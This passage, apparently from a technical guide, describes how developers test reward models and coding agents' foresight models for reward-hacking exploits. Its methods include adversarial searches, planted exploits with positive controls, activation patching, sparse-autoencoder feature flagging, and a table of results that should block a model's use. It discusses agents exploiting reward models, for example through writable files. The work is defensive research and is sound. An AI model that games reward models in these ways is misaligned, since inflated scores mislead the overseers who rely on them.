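They partly repaired the Qwen PRM by training it on exploits from half of the problems. In a fresh search on the other half, the number of affected problems fell from eight of 54 to between two and four, and the largest rise in score fell from 0.333 to around 0.2. Training on exploits found by random search worked at least as well as training on those from their more elaborate method.

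A model that withstands one attack may still be exploitable by another. Tiwari and colleagues searched for token strings that would raise the Qwen PRM's scores for flawed solutions, and failed, even though a policy quickly learned to exploit the same PRM in their training experiment. The search used only eight solutions, but the contrast is a good reason to run sandbox training even after a failed search.

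A search also needs a positive control. When Shihab and Afrin tried to test a Skywork PRM, their software couldn't read its output and recorded every score as zero. They excluded the result, which would have looked like perfect robustness. A developer can guard against such errors by first checking that the search finds the planted exploit in the copy that learned it.

These searches mostly find flaws in the PRM itself. To find inherited exploits in a coding agent's foresight model, the developer has to run every high-scoring change through both the original tests and the audit, as with the highest-scored states.

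### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools can help the developer find out why a setup scores highly. A typical reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of its final internal activations. The developer can use the same weights to calculate how much each component appears to contribute to the score. They can also use *activation patching*, which replaces a component's activations with those from another input and measures how the score changes.

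In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared these two methods on two open reward models and found that they disagreed about which components mattered. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A component can appear to contribute a lot and still make little difference when replaced, perhaps because other components compensate. Patching is therefore the better guide to causes. Matched pairs suit it well because the developer can copy activations from the state with the read-only file into the state with the writable one, and look for the components whose replacement removes the gap.

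A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, applied one to a reward function that they had reconstructed from a language model's behaviour. For each feature $i$, they calculated

$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\bar H_i$ is the feature's average contribution to the score on known hacked examples, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its contribution on ordinary ones. They flagged features that raised the score on hacked examples and had an $H_i$ above 2. Using the flagged features, they identified hacked outputs with over 90% precision and an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for a simple cut-off on the original reward.

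The method needs hacked examples to start with, and a planted exploit can supply them. Another way to choose features comes from *SAFER* (2025), which selects those whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected answers. A developer could make the same comparison on matched pairs with writable and read-only files. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score traces back to a few features.

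None of these tools can show that a foresight model is free of inherited exploit value. A feature that responds to file permissions looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the exploit, and the sparse autoencoder may not separate it from other features. The tools are more useful for explaining a gap that another test has already found.

### Results that should block the model

| Test | Result that should block use |
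|---|---|
| Matched pairs | The setup scores at least as high as honest work on any type of task, or the data can't rule this out |
| Planted exploit | The estimated detection rate is below what the hardest tasks require |
| Highest-scored states | An episode passes through an exploit, and its setup scores above honest work |
| Sandbox training | The agent uses a setup clearly more often than its starting policy did |
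| Search | A change the agent could make raises the score and the test pass rate, but not audited success, by enough to overtake honest work |

A failed positive control should also block the model until the developer has repeated the test properly. A smaller inherited gap, such as 0.05 on the easy task, needn't block a frozen model, since honest work still scores higher. But the developer shouldn't refit the model on observed rewards until they have dealt with the exploit.

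All of these tests become weaker when the developer reruns them after each adjustment to the model. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of catching a leak, and the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes. If the adjustments don't remove the leak, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five versions passes by luck. The developer should therefore hold back some tasks and planted exploits and test on them only once, with the version they intend to use. If they refit the model after that, they need a fresh set.
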